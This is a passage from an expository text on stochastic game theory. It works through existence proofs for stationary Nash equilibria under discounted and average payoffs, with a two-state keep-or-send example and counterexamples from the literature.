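- 1/4 + 3/4 × (0.9w₁ + 0.1w₂) from keeping,
- 3/4 × (0.1w₁ + 0.9w₂) from sending.

Sending is better when w₂ − w₁ is above 5/12, and keeping is better when it is below 5/12. By the earlier formula for this gap, the condition for sending is

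(10 + 5x − 15y) / (8 + 12x + 12y) > 5/12,

which simplifies to y < 1/3. Player 1 should therefore send if player 2 sends with probability below 1/3, and keep if that probability is above 1/3.

By the same calculation, player 2's payoff from state 1 exceeds their payoff from state 2 by (15x + 5y − 5) / (8 + 12x + 12y). Sending is again better when this gap is above 5/12, which simplifies to x > 5/6.

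Both rules hold in only one stationary equilibrium, where player 1 sends with probability x = 5/6 and player 2 with probability y = 1/3. If y were below 1/3, player 1 would always send, and player 2 would then always send too, which makes y equal to 1. If y were above 1/3, player 1 would always keep, and player 2 would then always keep too, which makes y equal to 0. So y must be 1/3, and player 2 is willing to randomise only if x = 5/6.

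The equilibrium payoffs follow from player 1's indifference in state 1:

w₁ = 1/4 + 3/4 × (0.9w₁ + 0.1w₂) = 3/4 × (0.1w₁ + 0.9w₂).

The solution is w₁ = 9/8 and w₂ = 37/24, or about 1.54. As a check, consider state 2. Player 2 keeps there with probability 2/3, so player 1's expected reward is 2, and the game moves to state 1 with probability 0.1 + 0.8/3 = 11/30. Player 1's payoff from state 2 is then

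1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × (19/30 × 37/24 + 11/30 × 9/8) = 37/24,

as required. Player 2's payoffs are the same with the states exchanged: 9/8 from state 2 and 37/24 from state 1.

### Shapley's argument for zero-sum games

For zero-sum games, Shapley gave a simpler proof, which needs neither Kakutani's nor Brouwer's theorem. The proof starts with any guess f(s) at player 1's payoff from each state s and uses it as the continuation payoff in the one-shot games. Each of these games is zero-sum, so by von Neumann's minmax theorem it has a *value*, which is an amount that player 1 can guarantee and player 2 can stop player 1 from exceeding. Let Φ(f) be the list of these values, one for each state.

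Sorin's account of the argument uses two properties of the value. Raising the continuation payoffs never lowers it, and raising all of them by the same amount c raises it by γc. So if two guesses differ by at most d in every state, the lists of values Φ produces from them differ by at most γd. This makes Φ a *contraction*, like the one-player operation in the first section. Applying it repeatedly from any starting point converges to the same list w, the only one with Φ(w) = w.

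Suppose player 1 uses an optimal strategy of the one-shot game in each state, with w as the continuation payoffs. By the same cancellation as before, this stationary strategy guarantees player 1 at least w(s) from every starting state s, even if player 2's strategy depends on the history. Player 2 can likewise keep player 1's payoff from exceeding w(s). If a player's strategy is within ε of optimal in every one-shot game, it is within ε/(1 − γ) of optimal in the whole game, which is 100ε when γ = 0.99.

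The argument fails when the players' interests are only partly opposed. A one-shot game may then have several equilibria with different payoffs, so there is no single value to use as the next guess. Even if a rule selects one equilibrium, its payoffs can jump when the guess changes slightly. In the keep-or-send game, only player 1 chooses in state 1. If the guessed gap between player 1's payoffs rises from just below 5/12 to just above it, player 1 switches from keeping to sending. Player 1's payoff hardly changes, because player 1 was almost indifferent, but player 2's reward rises from 0 to 3. Such a jump is impossible in a zero-sum game, because player 2's payoff is always the negative of player 1's.

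Applying Shapley's procedure to the keep-or-send game, with all payoffs initially set to zero, leads to an endless cycle. Both players keep in the first round. From the second round on, the following five choices repeat:

| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 7, 12, … | send | keep |
| 3, 8, 13, … | send | send |
| 4, 9, 14, … | keep | send |
| 5, 10, 15, … | keep | keep |
| 6, 11, 16, … | keep | keep |

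Zinkevich and colleagues proved that, in their version of the game without slips, the procedure never converges to the equilibrium payoffs when started from zero, whatever rule selects the one-shot equilibria. Each round of the procedure adds a stage at the beginning of the game, so the players would carry out the cycle's choices in reverse order. If they repeat this reversed cycle forever, neither can gain by deviating. Zinkevich and colleagues call this a *cyclic equilibrium*. It is not stationary, because the players' choices depend on the stage as well as the state.

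### Mixing once and mixing at each visit

Another shortcut, which skips the one-shot games, does not prove that a stationary equilibrium exists. Each player has finitely many pure stationary strategies, so for a given starting state, the payoffs of all the pure stationary profiles fit in a finite table. By Nash's theorem, the table has an equilibrium in which each player draws a pure stationary strategy at random. But a player who draws one at the start and follows it forever is not using a stationary strategy, and the result need not be an equilibrium of the stochastic game.

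Repeated matching pennies is a counterexample with a single state. At each stage, each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the sides match and loses 1 to player 2 if they differ. Each player has two pure stationary strategies, always heads and always tails. In the equilibrium of the table, each player tosses a coin at the start and shows the resulting side forever. Both have an expected payoff of 0, and neither can gain by switching to either pure stationary strategy. But a player who remembers the side the other showed at the first stage can win every later stage, which raises their normalised payoff from 0 to γ.

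The stationary equilibrium is to toss a new coin at every stage, so that past tosses give the opponent no information about the next one. Kuhn's theorem (see the first section) converts a single draw at the start into randomisation at each stage, but the converted strategy may need memory, so the two ways of randomising are not interchangeable for stationary strategies. Here, the player would toss a coin at the first stage and then repeat the side they showed at every later stage.

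Converting randomisation at every stage into a single draw at the start is just as demanding. Main and Randour (2022) point out in *Different strokes in randomised strategies* that randomising at every stage can produce infinitely many sequences of actions. An equivalent draw at the start must then choose among infinitely many pure strategies, infinitely many of which require unlimited memory. They prove that when players have only finite memory, randomising at the start achieves strictly less than randomising at each step.

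In matching pennies, one could still take the probabilities from the table and use them at every stage. With several states, even this can fail. For the keep-or-send game with γ = 3/4, the table for play that starts in state 1 is:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoff to player 1 | Payoff to player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep | keep | 1.375 | 0.188 |
| send | keep | 2.025 | 1.650 |
| send | send | 0 | 1.734 |
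| keep | send | 0.925 | 0 |

In the table's only equilibrium, player 1 draws "send" with probability 20/29 (about 0.69) and player 2 with probability 26/63 (about 0.41). The corresponding table for play starting in state 2 gives about 0.88 and 0.18. Neither pair matches the stationary equilibrium, which is 5/6 and 1/3 for both starting states. The tables assume that each player draws once and repeats that choice at every visit, whereas a player who randomises at each visit may send this time and keep next time. This changes how long the game stays in each state. The resulting payoff is still a weighted average of the table's entries, but the weights also depend on the transitions and the discount factor, so they generally differ from the probabilities of selecting those entries with a single draw.

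### What happens with infinitely many states

The theorem still holds if the states form an infinite list s₁, s₂, s₃, … and the rewards are bounded. Sorin obtains the equilibrium by successive approximation, keeping the first states on the list and replacing all the others with a single state that pays 0 and that play never leaves. This finite game has a stationary equilibrium. As the number of retained states grows, some sequence of these equilibria converges in every state, and its limit is an equilibrium of the original game.

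With a continuum of states, such as all the numbers between 0 and 1, this argument fails. Suppose two players choose heads or tails in each state, and both alternate in the same pattern on ever narrower intervals of states. Their choices always match, but on any fixed interval each player's share of heads approaches one half. In the limit, each player tosses a fair coin in every state, and their choices match only half the time. The payoffs therefore don't converge to the payoff from the limiting strategies. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2022), in *On Approximate and Weak Correlated Equilibria in Constrained Discounted Stochastic Games*, use strategies of this kind to show that payoffs can be discontinuous under the notion of convergence that makes the set of stationary strategies compact. With countably many states, the same notion means convergence in each state separately, and the payoffs are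 continuous.

Looking for a fixed point among payoffs instead, as Shapley did, does not work in general. He and Sun (2017), in *Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games*, explain that the set of equilibrium payoffs of a one-shot game need not be convex, so the standard fixed-point theorems do not apply. Adding all averages of these payoffs makes the set convex, but the players may then need a public random signal to coordinate on one of the equilibria.

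Counterexamples ruled out the general existence theorem that economists had long hoped for. *Discounted Stochastic Games With No Stationary Nash Equilibrium* (Levy, 2013) presented two games with a continuum of states and finitely many players and actions. One has deterministic transitions and no stationary equilibria, not even approximate ones. The other was meant as a counterexample for games whose transitions all have densities with respect to one fixed probability distribution, but McLennan found an error in it. *Corrigendum to “Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium”* (Levy and McLennan, 2014) replaced it with a new game by Levy, which has no stationary equilibrium for any discount factor.

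That game has eight players, and its states are the numbers from 0 to 1. From a state t below 1, play moves to a random point between t and 1 with probability at most 1/16. Otherwise it jumps to state 1, where it stays forever and all payoffs are zero. The most important payoffs are those of two players, C and D. They depend largely on the choices of two other players, A and B, who play a game with three actions each.

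The proof assumes that a stationary equilibrium exists and derives a contradiction. Let W(t) be the pair of totals obtained by adding up, over all states from t to 1, the equilibrium payoffs that C and D receive when play starts in each state. The players' incentives link these totals to the payoffs in t:

1. C and D each play against an opponent with exactly opposite rewards. How they randomise in state t depends on their expected payoffs from later states, and therefore on W(t).
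2. Two more players, E and F, earn rewards by guessing the signs of certain combinations of C's and D's choices. Their best guesses reveal the approximate direction of W(t).
3. These guesses slightly alter the game between A and B, leaving it with a single equilibrium. In that equilibrium, the payoffs of C and D point roughly in the opposite direction to W(t).

At t = 1 there is nothing left to add up, so the total W is zero. As t decreases from 1, each added payoff pulls W back towards zero, so W can never move away from zero. But the payoffs are not close to zero for t below 1, so W cannot stay at zero either. With a continuum of states, W changes continuously, whereas with a finite number of payoffs to add, it could jump back and forth across zero.

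E and F could escape the contradiction by randomising in states where they are indifferent. To prevent this, the rule that determines which combinations they must guess varies erratically with the state, like a Brownian path. The direction of W(t), by contrast, changes smoothly at almost every t, so it almost never coincides with a direction that would make E or F indifferent.

This counterexample works even when the rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously with the state. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak prove that games of this kind still have a stationary ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0, from every starting state. They group states with similar rewards and transitions and let each player use the same action probabilities throughout a group. In a finite game, letting ε shrink to zero gives an exact equilibrium in the limit, but no such limit exists in Levy and McLennan's game.

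Exact stationary equilibria do exist in some games with a continuum of states. He and Sun prove this for games in which each new state includes a random shock whose distribution depends on the previous state and actions only through their discrete components, such as whether a firm has entered a market.

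## Proving existence directly under average payoffs

The proof for discounted payoffs compares actions in a one-shot game for each state. This comparison fails under average payoffs because the payoff from a single stage doesn't affect the long-run average. In a single-class game, the average payoff is also the same from every starting state, so all actions would seem equally good in a one-shot comparison. Rogers therefore uses best replies in the whole game, first for irreducible games and then for single-class games with transient states.

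### Shares of time in an irreducible game

In an irreducible game, player i's average payoff under a stationary profile x is vᵢ = Σ q(s) rᵢ(s) from every starting state, where q(s) is the long-run share of time spent in state s. The expected rewards rᵢ(s) are polynomials in the players' probabilities, so they vary continuously with x. It remains to show that the shares q(s) also vary continuously with x.

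The shares satisfy q = qP, which gives one equation for each of the N states, and they add up to 1. Any one of the equations in q = qP follows from the others, so Rogers drops one, leaving N equations for N unknowns. Because the chain has a single recurrent class, these equations have exactly one solution, so their determinant is not zero. Each share is therefore a ratio of two polynomials in the players' probabilities whose denominator is never zero, so average payoffs are continuous in those probabilities.

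In the keep-or-send game, where player 1 sends with probability x and player 2 with probability y, the share of state 1 is

(0.1 + 0.8y) / (0.2 + 0.8x + 0.8y),

and the denominator is at least 0.2. Without slips, the share is y/(x + y), which has no limit as x and y both approach 0. It is always 1/2 along the line y = x and always 2/3 along the line y = 2x. Gillette's counterexample, which comes later, depends on a jump of this kind.

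Let T(x) now be the set of profiles in which every player uses a stationary strategy that is a best reply, in the whole game, to the others' strategies in x. T(x) is nonempty, and since average payoffs are continuous, T has a closed graph for the same reason as under discounting. Kakutani's theorem also requires T(x) to be convex. This is harder to show because a player's action probabilities affect the share of time spent in each state as well as the rewards, so the average payoff is not linear in those probabilities.

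### The optimality equation

Fix the other players' strategies and consider the decision process that one player then faces, with rewards r(s, a) and transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a). Suppose the player uses a stationary strategy σ with average payoff v. The *relative values* h(s) of σ solve

v + h(s) = r(s) + Σ P(s, s′) h(s′),

where r(s) and P are the expected rewards and transition probabilities under σ. In words, the average payoff plus the relative value of the current state equals the expected reward plus the expected relative value of the next state. The difference h(s) − h(s′) is how much more total reward the player can expect when starting in s instead of s′.

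Only differences between relative values matter, so we can set h to 0 in some state z. The equations then have exactly one solution. If there were two, subtracting one from the other would give numbers c and k(s), with k(z) = 0, that satisfy c + k(s) = Σ P(s, s′) k(s′). Weighting these equations by the shares of time and adding them gives c = 0. Each k(s) is then the expected value of k at the next state. So play can't leave the set of states where k is largest or the set where it is smallest. With only one recurrent class, these sets must overlap, so k is the same everywhere and equals 0.

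Now define the *shortfall* of action a in state s as

d(s, a) = v + h(s) − r(s, a) − Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′).

The shortfall is the total reward that the player loses by playing a once in s and then returning to σ. A negative shortfall means a gain. In each state, the average shortfall of the actions that σ uses is zero.

Suppose the player switches to another stationary strategy τ, which chooses a in s with probability τ(s, a) and spends a share q′(s) of the time in s. Multiply the definition of d(s, a) by q′(s) τ(s, a) and add over all states and actions. The relative values cancel, because q′ is unchanged by one step of the new chain. What remains is

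average payoff of τ = v − Σ q′(s) τ(s, a) d(s, a).

If no shortfall is negative, no stationary strategy earns more than v, so σ is optimal. Conversely, if d(s, a) is negative for some action, the player can switch to a in s and change nothing else. In an irreducible game, play keeps returning to s, so the average payoff rises. A strategy is therefore optimal in an irreducible game exactly when its average payoff and relative values satisfy the *optimality equation*

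v + h(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) } in every state s.

Let σ be optimal and let d be its shortfalls, none of which is negative. Another strategy τ also earns v exactly when the sum in the payoff formula is zero. Since every state has a positive share of time, this happens only if τ never uses an action with a positive shortfall. The best replies are thus all the strategies that mix, in each state, among the actions with zero shortfall. Any weighted average of two best replies is another, so the set of best replies is convex. Kakutani's theorem then gives a profile in which every player uses a best reply. Every irreducible game therefore has a stationary equilibrium, which is Rogers's first theorem on average payoffs.

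Rogers proves convexity with linear programming, where each equation for the shares has a dual variable. The dual variable for the equation that makes the shares add up to 1 is the average payoff, and the other dual variables are the relative values with their signs reversed. Dropping one equation has the same effect as setting h(z) = 0.

### Solving the keep-or-send game

We saw in the first section that both players must randomise in any stationary equilibrium of the keep-or-send game under average payoffs. Each must therefore be indifferent between keeping and sending. Let D be player 1's relative value in state 2 minus that in state 1. In state 1, the optimality equation requires

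- v₁ = 1 + 0.1D for keeping,
- v₁ = 0.9D for sending.

So D = 1.25 and v₁ = 1.125. In state 2, player 1's expected reward is 3(1 − y), and play moves to state 1, at a cost of D, with probability 0.1 + 0.8y. Hence

1.125 = 3(1 − y) − 1.25(0.1 + 0.8y),

which gives y = 7/16. Player 2 faces the same two equations in state 2, with the states exchanged, so player 2's average payoff is also 1.125. In state 1, player 2's expected reward is 3x, so

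1.125 = 3x − 1.25(0.1 + 0.8x),

which gives x = 5/8. These probabilities form the game's only stationary equilibrium under average payoffs.

As a check, play leaves state 1 with probability 0.6 and state 2 with probability 0.45, so it spends 3/7 of the time in state 1 and 4/7 in state 2. Player 1's average payoff is then 3/7 × 3/8 + 4/7 × 27/16 = 1.125, and player 2's is 3/7 × 15/8 + 4/7 × 9/16 = 1.125.

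The first section noted that a player can gain only a bounded total amount by using the history, and the relative values provide that bound. Since no shortfall is negative, the expected reward at any stage is at most v plus the expected fall in relative value from that stage to the next. When we sum this over the first n stages, all the relative values cancel except the first and the last, so player 1's expected total reward is at most 1.125n + 1.25, whatever player 1 does.

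*Perturbation Theory and Undiscounted Markov Renewal Programming* (Schweitzer, 1969) describes relative values as essentially partial derivatives of the average payoff with respect to the transition probabilities. For example, if the probability of leaving state 1 rose by 0.01 while rewards and all other transitions stayed the same, player 1's average payoff would rise by about 3/7 × 1.25 × 0.01, or 0.005.

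### Why transient states break convexity

In a single-class game, some states may be transient under some profiles. The shares of time are still unique, with a share of zero for every transient state, so average payoffs are still continuous and T still has a closed graph. But T(x) may no longer be convex. Rogers remarks that examples are easy to construct, and a single player with two states is enough:

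| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 1 | A |
| A | go | 1 | B |
| B | bad | −10 | A |
| B | good | 1 | A |

The strategy "stay, bad" averages 1, because play never returns to B after leaving it. "Go, good" also averages 1, because every reward along the way is 1. Now mix the two evenly in each state. Play leaves A half the time and always leaves B, so it spends two thirds of the time in A and one third in B. The expected reward in B is −4.5, and the average payoff is

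2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−4.5) = −5/6.

More generally, if the player goes with probability a and chooses "bad" with probability b, the average payoff is 1 − 11ab/(1 + a). This reaches its maximum of 1 only when a or b is zero. The optimal strategies therefore form two adjacent edges of the square of pairs (a, b), and this set is not convex.

The shortfalls explain why the mixture fails. For "go, good", the relative values of A and B are equal, and the only action with a positive shortfall is "bad", with a shortfall of 11. "Stay, bad" can use this action and still be optimal because it spends no time in B in the long run. The mixture keeps returning to B, where playing "bad" lowers its average payoff. Schweitzer and Federgruen (1976), in *The Functional Equations of Undiscounted Markov Renewal Programming*, show more generally that a strategy for a single-class problem is optimal exactly when the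 actions it uses in its recurrent states attain the maximum in the optimality equation. In transient states it may use any action. Mixing two optimal strategies can make a transient state recurrent, and the actions used there then affect the average payoff.

If every intended move fails with probability 0.01, sending play to the other state instead, the game is irreducible. "Stay, bad" then averages 0.89 because play spends 1% of the time in B, while "go, good" still averages 1. The optimal strategies are now those that always choose "good", and they form a convex set, as the proof for irreducible games requires.

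### Rogers's repair

Rogers considered using a more general fixed-point theorem, due to Eilenberg and Montgomery, that requires the set of best replies to be *contractible* rather than convex. A set is contractible if it can be shrunk continuously to a point within itself. The two edges in the example form a contractible set, since each can shrink to the corner where they meet. But Rogers could not show that the set of best replies is always contractible.

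The solution was to keep only the best replies whose own relative values satisfy the optimality equation in every state, including the transient ones. Let T*(x) be the set of profiles in which each player uses such a reply. For "stay, bad", setting h(A) = 0 gives h(B) = −11, and "good" has a shortfall of −11 in B, so "stay, bad" fails the equation and is excluded. The remaining strategies are those that always choose "good", which form a single edge of the square.

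A fixed point of T* is still an equilibrium, because T*(x) contains only best replies to x. To apply Kakutani's theorem, we need to show that T*(x) is nonempty and convex and that T* has a closed graph.

**Some best reply remains.** The player starts with a pure best reply σ and, if an action has a negative shortfall in some state s, switches to it there. The average payoff can't rise, because σ is already optimal, so the payoff formula implies that s is transient under the new strategy. The recurrent class is therefore unchanged, and we set the relative value of one of its states to 0. Before reaching the class, the player now gains something at every visit to s, so the relative value of s rises and no relative value falls. The player repeats this step while negative shortfalls remain. No pure strategy can come up twice, and there are only finitely many, so the process ends at one with no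 negative shortfalls. In the example, one switch from "bad" to "good" raises h(B) from −11 to 0. This is a version of Ronald Howard's policy-improvement method for decision processes.

**The remaining best replies form a convex set.** Rogers takes this from a theorem of Schweitzer's. We can prove it briefly by adapting Federgruen and colleagues' proof that relative values in certain zero-sum games are unique up to a constant. Suppose σ and τ both satisfy the optimality equation, with relative values h and k, and let u(s) = h(s) − k(s).

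The actions of σ have an average shortfall of zero measured with h and at least zero measured with k. By subtraction, u(s) is at most the expected value of u at the next state under σ. From a state where u is largest, σ therefore leads only to states where u is largest. By the same reasoning, τ leads from a state where u is smallest only to states where u is smallest. If u were not constant, these two sets of states would be disjoint, and a player who followed σ in the first and τ in the second would create two recurrent classes, which is impossible in a single-class game.

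So u is constant, and all the remaining best replies have the same relative values, up to a constant, and the same shortfalls. These best replies are exactly the strategies that use only actions with zero shortfall, and they form a convex set, as in the irreducible case.

**T\* has a closed graph.** With h(z) = 0 for a fixed state z, the average payoff and the relative values are the unique solution of a system of linear equations whose coefficients vary continuously with the profile, so they vary continuously too. If best replies with no negative shortfalls converge, and the opponents' strategies also converge, the limit has no negative shortfalls either.

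Kakutani's theorem now gives Rogers's second theorem, that every single-class game has a stationary equilibrium under average payoffs. Rogers writes out the proof for two players and notes that it works for any finite number. It also works for games in which the time between moves is random and the players want to maximise their reward per unit of time. In these games, only the mean time between moves matters, and it multiplies v in the optimality equation.

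In the equilibrium that the proof provides, no player gives up rewards in transient states, even though doing so would not affect their average payoff. Players may give up such rewards in other equilibria. *Nonlinear programming and stationary equilibria in stochastic games* (Filar, Schultz and colleagues, 1991) uses such an equilibrium to show that Sobel's characterisation of stationary equilibria fails in single-class games with transient states. In the example, a single player chooses between rewards of 1 and 0 in the first state, and either choice leads to a second state that pays 0 forever. Every strategy averages 0 and is therefore optimal, but tossing a coin in the first state violates Sobel's conditions.

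Filar and colleagues avoid the problem by using two lists of relative values for each player. The first reproduces what the player's strategy earns, and the second shows that no strategy earns more on average. In the example, the first state is worth 0.5 more than the second state in the first list, because the coin toss yields 0.5 on average, and at least 1 more in the second list.

### Sobel's proof and a later one

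Sobel used Brouwer's theorem instead of Kakutani's. Federgruen and colleagues found a gap in the proof, because the function in it combines three criteria for changing the probability of an action and can be discontinuous. They also pointed out that the criterion based on relative values is enough in a single-class game. With that criterion alone, the function has the same form as the one in the discounted Brouwer proof, except that the gain from an action is max{0, −dᵢ(s, a)}, where dᵢ is the shortfall computed from the player's current strategy. It is continuous because the average payoffs and relative values are. The average shortfall of the actions a player uses in a state is zero, so the earlier argument applies and all gains are zero at a fixed point. This means no shortfall is negative, so the profile is an equilibrium. Transient states cause no difficulty because the argument doesn't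 rely on the convexity of the best replies.

Lozovanu and Pickl's *On the Existence of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Average Stochastic Games* also treats the single-class case and credits the theorem to Rogers and Sobel. Its proof relies on a lemma that each player's average payoff is *quasi-concave* in that player's own strategy, which means that a mixture of two strategies never earns less than the worse of the two. The two-state example contradicts this lemma, since "stay, bad" and "go, good" both average 1 and their even mixture averages −5/6. The lemma is false even for irreducible games. In the version where moves fail with probability 0.01, the two strategies average 0.89 and 1, and their even mixture averages about −0.85.

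The source of the error is visible in Lozovanu and Pickl's earlier paper, *On Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games and Determining the Optimal Strategies*, which gives the argument in full. They describe a strategy by the share of time the player spends taking each action in each state. The average payoff is linear in these shares, so averaging the shares of two strategies also averages their payoffs. But the strategy with the averaged shares can mix the original two in proportions that differ from state to state, whereas quasi-concavity concerns mixtures with the same proportions in every state.

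Averaging the shares for "stay, bad" and "go, good" gives 1/2 for staying in A, 1/4 for going to B and 1/4 for choosing "good" in B. The corresponding strategy stays with probability 2/3 and never chooses "bad", so its average payoff is 1. The theorem is still correct, because neither Rogers's proof nor the corrected version of Sobel's uses the lemma.

### Countably many states

With infinitely many states, there may be no recurrent class, so ruling out two recurrent classes is not enough. For example, if play always moves from state n to state n + 1, it never returns to any state, and the long-run share of time in each state is zero.

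Federgruen (1978), in *On N-person stochastic games by denumerable state space*, proves that a game with countably many states has a stationary equilibrium if it satisfies any of several conditions on how play returns to states. The action sets may also be infinite if they are compact. The 1975 report by Federgruen and colleagues gives such conditions, along with continuity assumptions on rewards and transitions. One of the conditions requires that every stationary profile have a state that play reaches from any starting state, and that a single bound on the expected time to reach it hold for all starting states and profiles.

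Another condition requires the probability distributions over states reached from any two starting states to overlap after some fixed number ν of stages. For every pair of starting states and every stationary profile, the smaller of the two probabilities of each state, summed over all states, must be at least some fixed ρ > 0. The influence of the starting state is then multiplied by at most 1 − ρ every ν stages.

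Conditions of this kind keep the relative values bounded, and each player's equilibrium strategy again attains the maximum in the optimality equation in every state. However, Federgruen obtains the equilibria as limits of discounted equilibria as the discount factor tends to 1, rather than by applying a fixed-point theorem to average payoffs.

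## Deriving the average-payoff result from the discounted one

In games with transient states, Rogers had to exclude some best replies because the full set may not be convex. The proof for discounted payoffs avoids this problem because it involves comparing actions only in one-shot games, where the best replies always form a convex set. One can extend its conclusion to average payoffs either by rewriting the average payoff as a discounted payoff in another game or by letting the discount factor tend to 1.

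### Splitting the transitions

Suppose that part of the transition probabilities is the same in every state, whatever the players do. There is then a number δ between 0 and 1 and a probability distribution α over the states such that

p(s′ | s, a) = δ α(s′) + (1 − δ) p̃(s′ | s, a),

where the remainder p̃ is itself a transition rule. We can think of each transition as starting with the toss of a biased coin. With probability δ the coin shows heads, and chance draws the next state from α. Otherwise the next state follows p̃.

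Each state has a smallest probability of coming next, taken over all current states and action profiles. The largest possible δ is the sum of these minimums, and dividing each minimum by δ gives α. The sum is positive exactly when at least one state always has some chance of coming next. If it equals 1, the players have no influence on the transitions, and any smaller δ will do.

Now fix a stationary profile, and let P̃ be the transition matrix that it produces under p̃. The long-run shares of time q satisfy q = qP and add up to 1, so

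q = δα + (1 − δ) qP̃, and therefore q = δα(I − (1 − δ)P̃)⁻¹.

Multiplying by player i's expected rewards gives

average payoff = δ Σ α(s) Wᵢ(s), where Wᵢ = (I − (1 − δ)P̃)⁻¹ rᵢ.

Here Wᵢ(s) is player i's total discounted payoff from state s, without normalisation, in the game with transitions p̃ and discount factor 1 − δ. The formula follows from dividing play into rounds. Each head of the coin starts a new round in a state drawn from α, and a round lasts 1/δ stages on average. The chance that a round is still going after n stages is (1 − δ)ⁿ, which is also the weight that discounting gives to the reward at that point. The average payoff is the expected total for a round divided by its mean length. The transitions here already contain the restarts that were added earlier to turn a discounted payoff into an average one.

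The discounted game with transitions p̃ has a stationary equilibrium by Fink and Takahashi's theorem. If a player switches from it to another stationary strategy, none of that player's totals Wᵢ(s) rises, so the average payoff doesn't rise either. Since a player facing stationary opponents always has a stationary best reply, the profile is also an equilibrium under average payoffs.

The totals Wᵢ(s) also serve as relative values in the average game. Since PWᵢ = δαWᵢ + (1 − δ)P̃Wᵢ and the term δαWᵢ is the average payoff vᵢ, the discounted payoff equation Wᵢ = rᵢ + (1 − δ)P̃Wᵢ becomes

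vᵢ + Wᵢ(s) = rᵢ(s) + Σ P(s, s′) Wᵢ(s′).

The discounted equilibrium conditions likewise become the optimality equation for average payoffs, in transient states as well as recurrent ones. Rogers used this property to select best replies, whereas here it follows from the discounted equilibrium.

An equilibrium of the average game may not be an equilibrium of the discounted one. In the earlier example by Filar and colleagues, every choice is optimal under average payoffs, but under discounting the player must take the reward of 1. In an irreducible game, the average and discounted versions have the same stationary equilibria, because play starting from α can reach every state, so a poor choice in any state lowers the average.

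### The keep-or-send game as a discounted game

Because of the slips, transitions in the keep-or-send game have the split form above, with δ = 0.2 and α assigning probability 1/2 to each state. The remainder game is the same game without slips, with discount factor 0.8.

Both players must randomise in this game too. Player 1 can keep the game in state 1 forever for a total of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, and sending must be equally good, so 5 = 0.8W₁(2) and W₁(2) = 6.25. If player 2 sends with probability y, then in state 2

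6.25 = 3(1 − y) + 0.8 × (6.25(1 − y) + 5y) = 8 − 4y,

which gives y = 7/16. Player 2's totals are 5 from state 2 and 6.25 from state 1. If player 1 sends with probability x, then in state 1

6.25 = 3x + 0.8 × (6.25(1 − x) + 5x) = 5 + 2x,

which gives x = 5/8. These are the probabilities found earlier from the optimality equation. The average payoff is 0.2 × (5 + 6.25)/2 = 1.125, and the difference between the totals, 1.25, is the difference in relative values found before.

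### Ross's reduction and its extension

This method comes from the theory of one-player problems. *On the Reduction of Total-Cost and Average-Cost MDPs to Discounted MDPs* (Feinberg and Huang, 2015) traces it to Ross, who considered decision processes in which every action in every state leads to one particular state with at least some fixed positive probability, so α can put all its weight on that state. Gubenko and Štatland showed that a reduction is also possible under a more general condition, minorisation, which allows α to spread its weight over several states.

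The four-state example from the section on transitions has no common part. State 4 is unavoidable, but play may take several stages to reach it. Feinberg and Huang handle such cases for a single decision-maker by adapting a transformation that Akian and Gaubert used for zero-sum games in which players take turns.

Let z be the unavoidable state, and let μ(s) be the longest expected time to reach z from s, or to return to it if s = z, that the players could bring about together. Divide every reward in state s by μ(s). Then replace the transition probabilities with the following weights, which already include discounting:

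- for each s′ other than z, the weight is p(s′ | s, a) μ(s′)/μ(s);
- for z, the weight is whatever brings the sum of the weights to 1 − 1/μ(s).

The weight for z is never negative, because μ(s) is at least 1 plus the expected remaining time after any action profile. The new game therefore has a state-dependent discount factor of 1 − 1/μ(s). Feinberg and Huang obtain a single discount factor by adding a terminal state with zero payoff. In the four-state example, μ is 13, 12, 10 and 14 for states 1 to 4, and the single factor can be 13/14.

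Let u(s) be a player's total discounted payoff in the new game under a stationary profile. Multiplying the equation for u(s) by μ(s) and rearranging gives

u(z) + h(s) = r(s) + Σ P(s, s′) h(s′), where h(s) = μ(s)(u(s) − u(z)).

This is the equation for relative values in the original game, so u(z) is the player's average payoff. The calculation treats each action profile separately and uses the same μ for every player, so it works with any number of players. A stationary equilibrium of the new discounted game is therefore also an equilibrium of the original game under average payoffs, and every game with an unavoidable state has such an equilibrium. If μ is the same in every state, the method reduces to Ross's.

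### Letting the discount factor tend to 1

A limit argument also covers single-class games that have no unavoidable state, such as the three-state game from the section on transitions. In the 1960s, Hoffman and Karp studied the limit of discounted values in irreducible zero-sum games. As *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (2018) explains, they characterised this limit by a condition similar to the optimality equation.

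Fix a stationary profile and a player with average payoff v and relative values h. By the equation for relative values, the expected reward at stage t is

v + expected h(sₜ) − expected h(sₜ₊₁).

Multiplying by (1 − γ)γᵗ⁻¹ and adding over all stages gives the normalised discounted payoff from state s:

V(s) = v + (1 − γ) × (h(s) − h̄),

where h̄ is a weighted average of the expected relative values at stages 2, 3, 4 and so on. If no relative value exceeds H in absolute terms, the discounted payoff therefore differs from the average payoff by at most 2(1 − γ)H.

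In a single-class game, the same H works for all stationary profiles. If we set h(z) = 0 for a fixed state z, the relative values are continuous in the profile, as Rogers's proof requires. The set of profiles is closed and bounded, so the absolute values of the relative values have a maximum over it.

Let x be a stationary equilibrium of the discounted game, and suppose one player deviates to another stationary strategy. The deviation doesn't raise the player's discounted payoff, and the player's average payoffs before and after it each differ from the corresponding discounted payoffs by at most 2(1 − γ)H. The player's average payoff therefore rises by at most 4(1 − γ)H, so every discounted stationary equilibrium is a 4(1 − γ)H-equilibrium under average payoffs.

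For a sequence of discount factors that tends to 1, choosing a stationary equilibrium for each factor gives a sequence of stationary profiles. The set of such profiles is closed and bounded, so some subsequence converges to a stationary profile. The possible gain from deviating shrinks to zero along the subsequence, and average payoffs are continuous, so no player can gain by deviating from the limit. This gives a second proof that every single-class game has a stationary equilibrium under average payoffs.

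The limit also satisfies the optimality equation in every state. Let g(s) = (V(s) − V(z))/(1 − γ). The discounted equilibrium condition for an action a of one player, with r and p averaged over the other players' choices, is

r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) g(s′) ≤ V(z) + g(s).

As γ tends to 1, V(z) tends to the average payoff and g(s) to the relative value h(s), so this condition becomes the one for average payoffs. As in Rogers's proof, no player in the resulting equilibrium gives up rewards in transient states.

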